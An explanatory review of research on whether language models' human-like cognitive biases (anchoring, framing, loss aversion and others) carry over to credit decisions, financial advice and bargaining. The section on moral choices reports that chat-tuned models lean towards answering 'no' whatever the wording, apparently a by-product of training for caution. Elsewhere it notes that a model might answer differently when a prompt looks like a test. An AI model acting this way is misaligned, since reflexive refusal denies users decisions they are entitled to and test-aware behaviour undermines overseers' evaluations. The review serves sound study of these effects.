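# Do human-like cognitive biases in language models carry over to credit, financial advice and negotiation?

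## What are cognitive biases, and what would it mean for a model's bias to transfer?

A language model is a computer program that produces text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing to predict how a passage continues, and then train it further to follow instructions. A prompt is the text that a user or company gives the model, which may be a question or a whole loan file. An agent is a language model that takes actions for a user, such as making offers or purchases.

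Researchers have given language models the short choice and estimation problems that psychologists wrote for people, and the models sometimes make the same errors people do. Whether they also make those errors when assessing a mortgage or negotiating a price is a separate question, and answering it first requires some definitions.

### The standard behind the word "bias"

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgements or choices from a stated standard of correct reasoning. "Systematic" means that the errors tend in one direction rather than scattering randomly around the right answer. Without a standard, there is no basis for calling a pattern of answers an error. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) put psychologists' questions to four families of language models and used the two standards usual in economics: expected utility for choices and Bayes'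 rule for beliefs.

Expected utility theory assigns each possible outcome a number, its utility, for how much the decision-maker wants it. A gamble is then worth the sum of its utilities, each weighted by its probability:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

The rational choice is the option with the highest total. People depart from the theory in well-documented ways, but it still has wide support as an account of what they ought to do, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017). However, the same encyclopedia's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four major challenges to the theory, including one about aversion to risk, which comes up again below.

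Bayes' rule determines how much evidence should change a belief. The odds after the evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by how many times more probable the evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes a test of whether people follow this rule. Participants read short personality sketches and judged how likely each was to describe an engineer rather than a lawyer. Some were told that the sketches came from a pool of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others that the pool held 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. The sketches were the same, so only the starting odds differed, and the odds of "engineer" should have been about 5.4 times as high in the first group (70/30 divided by 30/70). Both groups gave essentially the same probabilities.

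A model can also make errors that people do not. Bini and colleagues therefore classify each answer as rational, human-like or neither, and only the human-like errors are evidence about whether models have acquired human biases.

### Anchoring, framing, loss aversion and risk aversion

Anchoring is the tendency for an estimate or offer to be pulled toward a number seen earlier. In the best-known demonstration, which Tversky and Kahneman report in the same article, the experimenters spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants, so everyone could see that the number was random. The experimenters then asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, and asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 in the group that saw a 10 and 45 in the group that saw a 65.

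To compare anchoring across tasks, researchers use the anchoring index:

anchoring index = (answer under the high anchor − answer under the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel of fortune this gives 20 ÷ 55, or 0.36. In an invented example closer to lending, a model values a house at $240,000 after seeing an earlier figure of $200,000, and at $265,000 after seeing $300,000. The answers differ by $25,000 and the anchors by $100,000, so the index is 0.25. At 0 the anchor has no effect, and at 1 the answer moves dollar for dollar with it. Studies with groups of people put each group's median answer into the formula, and *An Experimental Study on Anchoring Effect of Consumers' Price Judgment* notes that the result generally falls between 0 and 1.

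The index depends on the choice of anchors, and an absurdly distant anchor may affect estimates differently from a plausible one. To address this, Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, asked a separate group for estimates without any anchor, then set the anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates. The index also doesn't measure accuracy, so a model that values the house at $90,000 both times scores a perfect 0, whatever the house is worth.

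A framing effect is a change in choice caused by describing the same outcomes differently. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When the programmes were described in terms of lives saved, 72% preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. When other students saw the same programmes described in terms of deaths, 78% preferred the gamble to the certain death of 400. Bini and colleagues use a version with money to illustrate a violation of expected utility. Someone receives $1,000 and chooses between a further $500 for certain and an even chance of a further $1,000. Then the same person receives $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. Both times, the choice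 is between ending with $1,500 for certain and an even chance of ending with $1,000 or $2,000, yet most people take the certain option the first time and gamble the second.

Loss aversion means giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) asked 25 graduate students how large a prize they would need to accept a gamble with even chances of winning it or losing $100. The median answer was $202.

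Risk aversion is a preference for a sure amount over a gamble that pays more on average, and it can occur even when no losses are involved. In the same study, a sure $100 was about as attractive as a 71% chance of $200, a gamble worth $142 on average. A steady dislike of risk is often a taste rather than a bias. A person to whom the second hundred dollars matters less than the first will turn down many favourable gambles and still obey expected utility perfectly. The disease and money problems do show a departure from that standard, because the attitude to risk reverses with the wording. When a model advises someone, the relevant taste is the client's. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) take this view in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, arguing that an agent serves its user best when its attitude to risk suits the user's goals.

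### Reading a certainty equivalent off a list

Attitudes to risk need a measure as well, and the usual one is the certainty equivalent: the sure amount that a decision-maker finds as good as a given gamble. Asking for it outright invites a careless answer, so experimenters infer it from a list of simple choices. Mikaelson and colleagues offer models a 50% chance of 20 tokens, and otherwise nothing, against a sure amount that runs from 5 to 15 tokens. Part of an invented set of answers might look like this:

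| Sure amount (tokens) | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | gamble | gamble | gamble | sure | sure | sure |

The model switches to the sure amount between 7 and 8 tokens. In their 1992 study, Tversky and Kahneman set the certainty equivalent at the midpoint between the highest sure amount a person rejected and the lowest they accepted, which here gives 7.5. The gamble pays 10 tokens on average, so this model gives up 2.5 tokens of average payoff for certainty, which makes it risk-averse. A certainty equivalent above 10 would make it risk-seeking. A risk-neutral model has no reason to prefer either option at exactly 10, and if it takes the sure tokens there, its midpoint is 9.5 rather than 10 because the list moves in steps of one token.

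People usually go through such a list once. A model may answer the same prompt differently on another run, so Mikaelson and colleagues present each of the eleven choices 50 times. They acknowledge that they cannot tell from the list whether a low certainty equivalent comes from a dislike of risk or from having little use for more tokens.

### One loan file, altered in two ways

Much of the research on models in lending concerns something other than cognitive bias, although both are called "bias". A paired test shows the difference. It uses two copies of one loan application that differ in a single feature, with the same income, debts and property in each.

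In one pair, the feature is an earlier reviewer's recommendation to lend $200,000 in one copy and $300,000 in the other. If the model's own figure moves in the same direction, that looks like anchoring. Whether it is an error depends on what the reviewer knew. A recommendation from someone who had met the applicant and checked the payslips is evidence, and Bayes' rule requires the model to give it some weight. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) presented models with the same high and low numbers, described once as the output of an unrelated random-number generator and once as figures from a reliable reference source, and computed a separate anchoring index for each. Only the random number's influence is clearly a bias. To show that a model is biased when it follows earlier recommendations in loan files, a study must establish how much weight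 those recommendations deserved.

In the other pair, the feature is the neighbourhood. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 8,373 real American mortgage applications. They changed the neighbourhood's minority share of the population and its income relative to the metropolitan area, keeping the income as closely matched as they could, and left the applicant's details unchanged. The files never stated the applicant's race. If the model refuses more often when the neighbourhood is mostly Black or Hispanic, it shows a group disparity, which is a departure from equal treatment in which otherwise identical cases are treated differently according to race, sex or another social group.

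A model can show either problem without the other. It might follow every earlier recommendation too closely, but equally so for all applicants, or it might ignore earlier numbers completely and still refuse more people from certain districts. A disparity is therefore not evidence of anchoring. However, if earlier reviewers recommended smaller loans in some neighbourhoods, a model that anchors to the same degree on every applicant's file will pass that disparity on.

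### Same direction, similar size, prediction across models

A laboratory task is a short, artificial choice or estimate built to isolate one bias. Suppose a model anchors in such a task. The bias transfers if it also appears in an applied decision, such as approving a loan, recommending a portfolio or agreeing on a price. "Appears" can mean three things, and each supports a different claim.

In the weakest sense, a bias transfers if its effect has the same direction in both settings. For example, a high anchor raised the estimate in the laboratory, and a high earlier valuation raises the loan. This shows that the bias occurs in this kind of work, so a lender should test for it, but it doesn't show how much the bias would cost.

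If the bias were also of similar size in both settings, a lender could estimate how much it shifts the model's figure. With an index of 0.25 in both, an earlier valuation $40,000 too high would add about $10,000. Few experiments can support such an estimate, for reasons that Kessler and Vesterlund (2015) give in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*, which is about experiments on people. The outcome can be written as a function of everything that influences it, Y = f(X₁, X₂, … Xₙ), where X₁ is the factor that the experimenter varies. The direction carries over if Y always moves the same way as X₁ increases, whatever the other factors are. The size carries over only if the effect of X₁ is linear and doesn't depend on the other factors. In a loan file, the effect very likely does depend on them. An anchor that moves a bare guess by a quarter of the gap may hardly move a valuation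 based on ten recent sales in the same street. Kessler and Vesterlund conclude that most laboratory studies are meant to predict only the direction, and that critics who fault them over size are attacking a claim that few experimenters make.

Prediction across models means that the models most biased in the laboratory are also the most biased at work. A bank that wants to choose a model by its score on a bias test needs this, and it can't be inferred from a match in direction or average size. Suppose three models have bias indices of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in the laboratory and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 on loan files. The direction and average size are the same in both settings, but a bank that picks the model with the lowest laboratory index gets the one most biased on loans. If the loan indices were instead 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, the biases would be a tenth as large as in the laboratory, but the test would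 still rank the models correctly.

Reversed rankings occur, at least for social attitudes. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) compared models' scores on human questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality with their behaviour in later tasks. The correlations across models were weakly positive or negative, and for sexism and racism some of the models that behaved worst had the best scores. These results don't cover anchoring or loss aversion, so they show how tests of cognitive bias could fail but not that they do.

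People can also share a bias without its strength in one situation predicting its strength in another. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 study, 22 of the 25 students showed the full expected pattern, which includes risk aversion for both likely gains and unlikely losses. Yet the correlation between a student's certainty equivalents in those two situations was only 0.05, so knowing how risk-averse a student was in one was almost no help in predicting the other. Mikaelson and colleagues likewise see no guarantee that a model's answers to their lotteries predict what it does as an agent.

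### Present use in lending, advice and bargaining

Lending has the firmest figures on AI use. Agarwal and colleagues report that 38% of mortgage lenders used AI in 2024, and that 63% of those relied on outside suppliers for tasks such as sorting documents, underwriting and scoring risk. The 38% covers all kinds of AI, so the share of lenders using language models in credit decisions must be smaller, probably much smaller. Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae, the two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from American lenders, have since issued rules requiring lenders to document and oversee their AI systems, Freddie Mac in December 2025 and Fannie Mae in April 2026.

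It is less clear how widely language models are used for financial advice. Bini and colleagues write that banks and financial technology firms are building generative AI into customer service, advice and risk assessment, but the reports they cite are from 2023 and 2024, so they describe the start of the trend better than its current extent. People can also ask a general-purpose chatbot the same questions without going through a bank.

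Figures for bargaining are harder to find. A model that bargains acts as an agent, exchanging offers with the other side after the user tells it what to buy or sell and the worst acceptable price. The other side's opening offer is a number the model sees early, and the other side has every reason to choose one that will sway the model.

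## Which human-like biases do language models show in laboratory tasks, and why?

The worry about opening offers comes from laboratory tasks, in which models show anchoring and several other human biases. The frequency of these biases varies widely with the model, the bias and the method of counting. Their causes also matter, because a response learned from one famous experiment has little bearing on lending, while sensitivity to every number in the prompt could affect every loan application.

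### Eight biases in 45 models

Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested 45 models for eight biases. With psychologists, they wrote 220 short scenarios with blanks to fill in, such as one about a craftsman trying to work out the average weight of a tool. Filling each scenario's blanks in 25 ways gave 5,500 versions, and writing each version at five levels of detail gave 27,500 prompts. The models ranged from a Qwen 2.5 model with half a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models produced about 2.9 million answers, which a program matched to the options in each scenario.

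Averaged over all eight biases, the share of answers that fitted the bias ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for the smallest Qwen model. The share also varied widely between biases. With the shortest prompts, 13% of answers fitted confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes), 39% fitted anchoring, and 56% fitted representativeness (judging likelihood by resemblance to a stereotype). Strong models of the time also showed anchoring: GPT-4.1 gave the anchored answer 21% of the time and o4-mini 28%.

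Larger models did better, with the clearest gains below 32 billion parameters. Longer prompts, which added background and sometimes asked for an objective answer, had mixed effects. They cut availability bias (judging likelihood by whatever comes easily to mind) from 28% of answers to 13%, but raised overattribution (explaining behaviour by someone's character when circumstances may be responsible) from 33% to 46%.

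These percentages count biased answers without comparing them with answers to a neutral version of the same scenario, so a model that picked at random between two options would be scored as 50% biased. The weakest models may therefore be bad at the task rather than biased. The scoring can also treat a reasonable preference as an error. In Knipper and colleagues' example of "prospect theory bias", a model chooses between 100 coins for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 and a 20% chance of losing 50. The gamble averages 150 coins, and taking the sure 100 counts as biased, although an ordinary dislike of risk would explain it. The error is much clearer in their framing example, where a model that chooses a surgeon with an 83% success rate over one with an 11% mortality rate has chosen the surgeon who loses more patients.

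### Sure gains, risky losses

Bini and colleagues used fewer questions and a stricter standard. They tested twelve models released between 2022 and 2024 on sixteen classic questions, six about preferences and ten about beliefs. They ran each question 100 times per model. When a question needed two answers from the same person, they put both parts in one prompt so that each run stood for one participant.

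One of the preference questions is the familiar pair of gambles, worded first as a gain on top of $1,000 and then as a loss from $2,000. If w is whatever else the decision-maker owns, strictly preferring the sure option in the first scenario means

u(w + 1,500) > ½u(w + 1,000) + ½u(w + 2,000)

and strictly preferring the gamble in the second means the same expression with the sign reversed. No utility function satisfies both. Either answer is acceptable alone, and the error exists only in the combination:

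| Given $1,000, possible gain | Given $2,000, possible loss | Does a strict preference fit expected utility? | Label in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| sure | sure | yes, with a dislike of risk | rational |
| gamble | gamble | yes, with a liking for risk | other |
| sure | gamble | no | human-like |
| gamble | sure | no | other |

GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the human-like pair of answers in all 100 runs, and Llama 3 70B never did. The wording therefore affected three of the models, but the question is a weak test of financial decisions. Both options average $1,500 on top of w, so a model that is indifferent to risk can follow the wording without lowering its expected payoff. The results don't show whether the wording would still affect the answers if the sure option paid $50 less.

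The four largest models gave human-like answers at very different rates depending on the question. The table shows five of the sixteen questions. Ambiguity aversion is a preference for known odds over unknown ones, and base-rate neglect is the failure to use the starting odds.

| Human-like answers in 100 runs | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired gambles | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
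| Loss aversion | 0 | 66 | 88 | 0 |
| Ambiguity aversion | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Anchoring | 0 | 57 | 0 | 100 |
| Base-rate neglect | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The newer and larger models gave more human-like answers to preference questions and more rational answers to belief questions. Compared with their predecessors, the four large models were 23 percentage points less likely to answer a preference question rationally and 41 points more likely to answer a belief question rationally. Compared with smaller models of the same generation, they were 33 points less likely to do so on preference questions and 24 points more likely on belief questions. These results come from twelve models that their developers have since replaced, and from only six preference questions, so they are too limited to establish a general rule about what happens as models grow.

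Knipper and colleagues found the opposite effect of size, with larger models less biased on framing and prospect theory too. The results can both be right, because many of the smallest models in the Knipper study are much weaker than any that Bini and colleagues tested. A model that calculates averages correctly will also do well on a choice like the one between 100 sure coins and a gamble worth 150 on average, but this skill doesn't help when the averages are equal.

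Bini and colleagues then gave the six models that could read charts two tasks closer to finance. In one, a chart showed 40 past values of a random series and the model forecast the next ones. Each value was a fraction ρ of the previous value plus random noise, so a forecaster who overestimates ρ expects recent movements to last longer than they do. One step ahead, the large models forecast as if they had ρ about right, while their smaller versions overestimated it, as people do. But the large models' rational beliefs were fragile even within the laboratory. These models overestimated ρ when forecasting five steps ahead, and also one step ahead when the prompt described the process more fully, including its formula, which makes no difference to people.

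The other task showed price charts for 1,000 real stocks and asked how much of a 1,000-unit endowment to invest in each. People invest more when the eye-catching days on a chart are good ones. In most comparisons, the larger models leaned towards this pattern more than the smaller ones did.

### Moral choices and the answer "no"

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 moral dilemmas. The models showed a stronger omission bias, which is a preference for inaction over action, than the people did. A further study found that most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", a bias not seen in people, so their advice flipped with the wording of the question.

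404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of a person on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model with a tendency to answer no will say no both when asked whether the person should leave the call to help and when asked whether they should stay on it. Both biases persisted when Cheung and colleagues used everyday dilemmas. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that the human participants showed neither bias in those dilemmas. If the tendency carried over to lending, a model would answer no to both "Should we approve this loan?" and "Should we decline this loan?"

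Results on moral choices are generally fragile. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, re-examined earlier work and found that models changed their choices when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that the earlier claims about models' moral judgements could not be upheld. This objection applies less to Cheung and colleagues' comparison of opposite wordings, because they set out to measure sensitivity to wording. But it applies to any test that presents each choice in only one format, including tests about money.

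### Copying what people did

The simplest explanation for a human-like bias is that models learn it from text written by people. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* treats cognitive biases as pervasive in language and therefore harder to remove than social biases, which developers can address by rebalancing the data. It also notes that human shortcuts often work well, and suggests judging each one by its real-world results.

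Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested how readily models copy. They told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 about two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, which exchange one for one. In one experiment, they told the models that people preferred 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas, and gave similar examples. These choices don't show a preference for Tenits as a currency, because 28 Tenits are simply worth more than 26 Tanas. Yet when the models weighed a sure payment against a lottery that paid in one currency or the other, they favoured sure payments in Tenits over equal payments in Tanas.

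Copying was less common when it lowered the payoff. In a version where people did prefer one currency, 37.5% of runs followed that preference when doing so did not lower the average payoff, and 17% followed it when doing so halved the average payoff.

To test loss aversion, Yechiam and Tarabeih offered the models coin tosses that paid $6 on one side and lost between $2 and $7 on the other. Before choosing, the models read the results of an invented experiment in which people had been either loss-averse or the reverse. The researchers then estimated a coefficient, which is how many times more a loss weighs than an equal gain. If a model accepted a possible loss of $4 but refused one of $5, its coefficient was between 6 ÷ 5 and 6 ÷ 4, and the researchers recorded the midpoint, 1.35.

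| Average loss-aversion coefficient | GPT-4o | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| After reading about loss-averse people, sample of 10,583 | 1.26 | 1.74 |
| After reading about loss-averse people, sample of 43 | 1.22 | 1.74 |
| After reading about gain-seeking people, sample of 10,583 | 1.07 | 0.94 |
| After reading about gain-seeking people, sample of 43 | 1.07 | 0.93 |

The size of the sample made almost no difference, although 43 participants are much weaker evidence about people in general than 10,583. Reading about loss-averse people made the models turn down favourable bets. Qwen's score of 1.74 is close to that of a model that refuses once the loss reaches $4, when the toss still gains a dollar on average. Reading about gain-seeking people left the models roughly neutral. Their scores, in the lower rows, are close to those of a model that weighs gains and losses equally, which by this method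 scores 1.10 if it declines the break-even toss and 0.93 if it accepts it.

Scientific papers had a similar effect. GPT-4o's loss aversion coefficient was 1.79 when the prompt included the abstract of a review that put human loss aversion at 1.96, and 1.04 when the abstract put it at 1.07. Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that research on biases can become a self-fulfilling prophecy for models. This goes somewhat beyond the experiment, because the prompt told the models to use only the information provided, so they were partly following instructions when they followed the paper. All of these experiments also changed the prompt rather than the training data, so they show that models copy what is in the prompt, and only suggest that they copied in the same way during training.

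Results from Bini and colleagues fit this account. Starting a prompt by asking the model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility raised rational answers by 4.3 percentage points on questions about preferences and 3.3 on questions about beliefs. Asking it to think of itself as a real-world retail investor lowered them by 3.9 points on preferences and had no clear effect on beliefs. They then added a summary of the classic findings on human errors about risk to the rational-investor prompt, with an instruction to avoid those errors. On the three questions that tested those errors, rational answers fell by about 29 points and human-like answers rose by about 20. Bini and colleagues attribute this to information overload. Copying would also explain it, since the summary describes in detail how people choose.

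If copying is the main cause, a model's bias should match how people behave in texts that resemble the task. A model trained on text about cautious loan officers and reckless traders would be cautious with loans and reckless with trades, and its results on a coin-toss test would predict neither. The prompt would also give the model behavior to copy if it included other lenders' decisions or a market report that investors are selling. The currency experiment suggests that models copy less when copying is plainly costly, but the cost is seldom so easy to see in a real portfolio.

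### Pretraining, tuning and where the bias enters

Models learn in stages, and a bias could enter at any of them. Pretraining teaches a model to continue text. Instruction tuning then trains it on examples of requests paired with good responses, and preference training pushes it towards answers that human raters like.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the effects of pretraining and instruction tuning by swapping the instruction data between two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. These models were useful because their developers had published the training data, and because tuning had moved some of their biases in opposite directions. One measure covered belief bias, the tendency to let how believable a conclusion is affect whether an argument is judged valid. On a scale from −1 to 1, where zero means no systematic bias, tuning moved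 T5 from −0.03 to 0.50 and OLMo from 0.04 to −0.32.

They tuned each model on its own instruction data and on the other's, three times each with different random settings, and scored the results on 32 biases. Unlike the scores of Knipper and colleagues, these are based on comparing every test prompt with a neutral version. For anchoring, both prompts contain a question about what share of a budget to allocate, but the test prompt begins with a question about whether the share should be more than 74%. Models with the same pretraining had more similar scores across the 32 biases than models with the same instruction data. The same was true of versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had tuned.

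Itzhak and colleagues argue that tuning still matters because it brings out a tendency created in pretraining. The original pretrained models scored near zero on the measures where their tuned versions scored high, and the same researchers had found in 2024 that instruction tuning can strengthen biases. However, their models are small and old by current standards, and the experiment swapped only instruction data, so it did not test preference training.

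Bini and colleagues conjecture that preference training makes large models more human-like in matters of taste, because raters reward answers that match their own preferences. They also conjecture that more data and computing power make the same models better at statistics. Their twelve models differ in too many ways to test this explanation.

Cheung and colleagues have more direct evidence on tuning in general. PsyPost reports that the chat version of Llama 3.1 showed omission bias and the leaning towards "no", while the pretrained version did not. Centaur, a model that researchers had tuned on people's answers in psychology experiments, didn't show them either. These results are consistent with those of Itzhak and colleagues, whose pretrained models also looked unbiased before tuning. The human participants had no leaning towards "no", so copying human choices is very unlikely to be its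 source. It looks like a by-product of training chatbots, perhaps of teaching them to be careful.

If pretraining sets the pattern, products built on the same base model should share it, and a bank that tests one learns something about the others. If the pattern comes from tuning for chat, it may change with the next release of the same product. It may also be strongest in tasks that resemble conversation, such as a customer asking for advice, and weaker in a system that a lender has retrained to score credit files.

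### Famous problems and disguised ones

Psychologists' best-known questions appear in textbooks, articles and websites, usually with the correct answers and an explanation of how people get them wrong, so they may appear many times in a model's training data. The model could then repeat either the right answer or the famous wrong one from memory, and neither would be strong evidence of how it judges a new case.

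The clearest evidence comes from Jev, a model made by the company TypeSafe for fast automated decisions. Jev reads a written scenario and returns a probability for each listed option instead of writing text, so that other software can act on the result. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, collected 41,500 responses from it in the autumn of 2026. One task concerned the conjunction fallacy, the belief that two things together are more likely than one of them alone. That is impossible, because every case in which both A and B are true is also a case in which A is true:

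P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

The question describes a person and asks whether they are more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have that occupation and also belong to an activist group. Jev answered correctly in all 500 runs of the original version but incorrectly in all 500 runs of an edited version with the same logic, where its confidence averaged about 95%.

The result from a single edited problem could be a fluke, so Imperatrice and colleagues wrote 30 more, varying the subject, the wording, the language and the plausibility of the added detail. Jev was wrong in 54% of 15,000 responses, although the original problem alone would have suggested that it does not commit the conjunction fallacy. It always got eleven of the problems right and always got nine wrong, and in two problems, changing only the order of the options raised its accuracy from 0% to 100%.

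Memory is the obvious explanation, though Imperatrice and colleagues say they haven't established it, and some of their other results count against a simple version of it. Jev also gave the right answer in every run to nine trick questions where the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. Three of those were adaptations, so it can sometimes apply the right reasoning to an altered problem.

Memorization can also affect tests of anchoring. Bini and colleagues took their anchoring question from Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 article, which reported the wheel-of-fortune experiment. A model that has memorized the actual percentage of United Nations members that are African doesn't need to estimate it, so it will look immune to anchoring. If a model has instead memorized the published human estimates, it may reproduce them and look biased.

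A model that has only memorized the answer to a famous problem should stop giving it when the problem looks different, as it does in a loan file. A memorized human error should therefore disappear at work. If the model memorized the correction instead, as Jev may have done, the laboratory result is falsely reassuring and the error may return at work. This second case is more dangerous for a lender, because a supplier would advertise a good score on the famous questions. A simple test is to keep the problem's logic, change everything else and see whether the answer stays the same.

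### How a number gets into the answer

Anchoring may arise without any specific pattern in the training data. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text based on all the text before it, so a number in the prompt can affect the answer even if it is irrelevant to the question.

Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, measured this without waiting for the model to answer. The prompt reports a number from a spinner or wheel and asks for a percentage, such as the share of Asian countries in the United Nations. A program then reads off the probability that the model gives to each reply from "0%" to "100%", and rescales these so that they sum to one. With pᵢ as the rescaled probability of the reply i%, the model's expected answer is

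E = 0·p₀ + 1·p₁ + … + 100·p₁₀₀

and the anchoring effect is E after the high number minus E after the low one. This can detect a shift that is too small to change the most likely reply. Valencia-Clavijo kept the original question about African countries as a check and left it out of the totals, since the models might have memorised it.

With anchors of 10 and 65, the median shift across six models was 7.17 percentage points. That is an anchoring index of 0.13, about a third of the figure for people in the wheel-of-fortune experiment, who answered a different question. The effect was mostly in the same direction with other pairs of anchors, such as 15 and 70. It varied a lot between models, and Llama 2 sometimes moved away from the anchor. All six models were small, with seven billion parameters or fewer, and one of them, GPT-2, dates from 2019.

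Jev, a 2026 model, can react in the same way. Imperatrice and colleagues described a shoplifting case to it and included the sum of two thrown dice. Jev's probabilities implied a sentence of 6.25 months when the sum was 3 and 6.55 months when it was 9. In the experiment on legal professionals that inspired the test, the average sentences were 5.28 and 7.81 months. The anchoring index is 0.05 for Jev and 0.42 for the professionals. Jev's effect is small, but the dice are clearly irrelevant to the case. In a separate paired test, Jev recommended an opening price for a car, and the customer's race made almost no difference. The only racial gap distinguishable from zero was $12.30 in favour of Black customers, on prices of about $29,500.

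A model's probabilities can change a lot while its chosen answer barely changes. In the classic framing problem, describing the outcomes as losses reduced how often Jev chose the certain option from 100% to 97%, a far smaller drop than in people, but the probability it gave to the risky option rose by 34 percentage points. In an edited version of the problem, the same change of wording lowered that probability by 11 points, the opposite of the usual framing effect. Jev also refused every time to put more money into a failing project, but mentioning the money already spent raised the probability it gave to investing from 1% to between 6% and 7%.

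Such shifts matter when software acts on a threshold. Imperatrice and colleagues imagine a customer-service system that handles a request automatically if its probability is at least 80% and otherwise passes it to a person. A drop from 83% to 77% would send the request to a person, even though the model's preferred answer is the same. A lender that approves loans automatically above a cut-off would have the same problem, and a test that recorded only "approve" or "refuse" could miss the shift.

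If numbers affect models this directly, anchoring should appear in any task that puts irrelevant numbers in the prompt, and loan files and negotiations are full of numbers. The size of the effect is much harder to predict, because the rest of the prompt also affects the answer. In the sentencing task, Jev's average confidence never exceeded 17.6% at any dice sum, and a model with so little information to go on is easier to sway. An opening offer would then have the most influence on the price of something unusual, such as a painting or a small private company, and much less on the price of a car whose market value is in the prompt.

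## How well do human laboratory findings predict decisions outside the laboratory?

Economists have argued for decades about whether a bias that people show in a stripped-down laboratory task persists when they have a full file to read, real money at stake and a manager to answer to. Their evidence can't settle whether language models' biases carry over, but it gives some idea of what tends to carry over and what hinders it.

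### Eight differences, and which of them apply to a model

Several of the differences in this table come from Levitt and List's much-debated critique of generalising from economic experiments, *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?* (2007).

| Difference | Laboratory task | Applied decision | Counterpart for a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | a few dollars | a loan or a house | None. A prompt can name a large sum, but the model doesn't gain or lose it |
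| Experience | usually a new game | years in the job | Partial. A model has trained on text about lending, but seldom on the results of its own decisions |
| Feedback | little or none | profits, defaults, complaints | Only if someone adds results to the prompt or the training data |
| Information | one or two numbers | a whole file | Full. A prompt can hold either |
| Repetition | usually about an hour | a long stream of cases | Only if earlier cases stay in the prompt |
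| Other parties | none, or a stranger | people who may exploit a bias | Full |
| Rules | a few fixed options | law, company policy, open-ended choices | Full, through instructions and software limits |
| Accountability | an experimenter watches | managers, clients and courts | Indirect. The firm answers for the decision |

A bias can cost more money outside the laboratory than inside it because other parties can exploit it. Levitt and List give the example of bookmakers, who set betting lines to take advantage of bettors' biases. Similarly, a seller who expects to negotiate with a widely used model could first test opening offers on another copy of it.

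Experiments on people may recruit student volunteers rather than the people who approve mortgages, and professionals sometimes behave differently from students in the same game. Models are easier to study in this respect because a bank can test the model it plans to use, although it also has to reproduce the instructions and software the model will be used with.

### Levitt and List's argument and a reply

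Levitt and List wrote mainly about experiments on fairness, generosity and trust. In their account, the utility a person gets from an action has two parts:

U(a, v, n, s) = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v)

Here a is the action and v is the size of the stakes. W is the effect on the person's wealth, and M is the moral satisfaction or discomfort from the action. M also depends on n, the strength of the social norms against the action, and on s, how closely other people are watching. Laboratory participants know that someone is recording what they do, which raises s, so they should act more generously there than elsewhere.

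An experiment by List with sports-card dealers supports this. In the laboratory, dealers who received higher offers handed over better cards, as professional grading confirmed. List then sent buyers to make similar offers at a card show, where the dealers didn't know about the experiment. There, dealers supplied high quality only when their reputation was at stake, and price had little relation to quality when the buyer couldn't get the card graded or was unlikely to come back.

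The argument that people behave differently under scrutiny in the laboratory applies less to anchoring or framing. Levitt and List note that moral concerns play no part in a choice such as one between a stock index and a bond index, where only wealth matters. Bargaining does involve moral concerns, so scrutiny matters more there. A language model has no reputation to protect, but training could still teach it to answer differently when a prompt looks like a test.

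Levitt and List's point about context applies more directly to models. Players in a cooperation game behave very differently when the experimenter calls it the "Community" game rather than the "Wall Street" game. People also bring their own context. Orma players, from one of fifteen small-scale communities in a study that Levitt and List cite, likened a public goods game to the *harambee*, a local collection for projects such as a school or road, and gave generously. The experimenters controlled the rules but not what the game reminded players of. A model that copies its training text would likewise respond to whatever the task resembles in that text.

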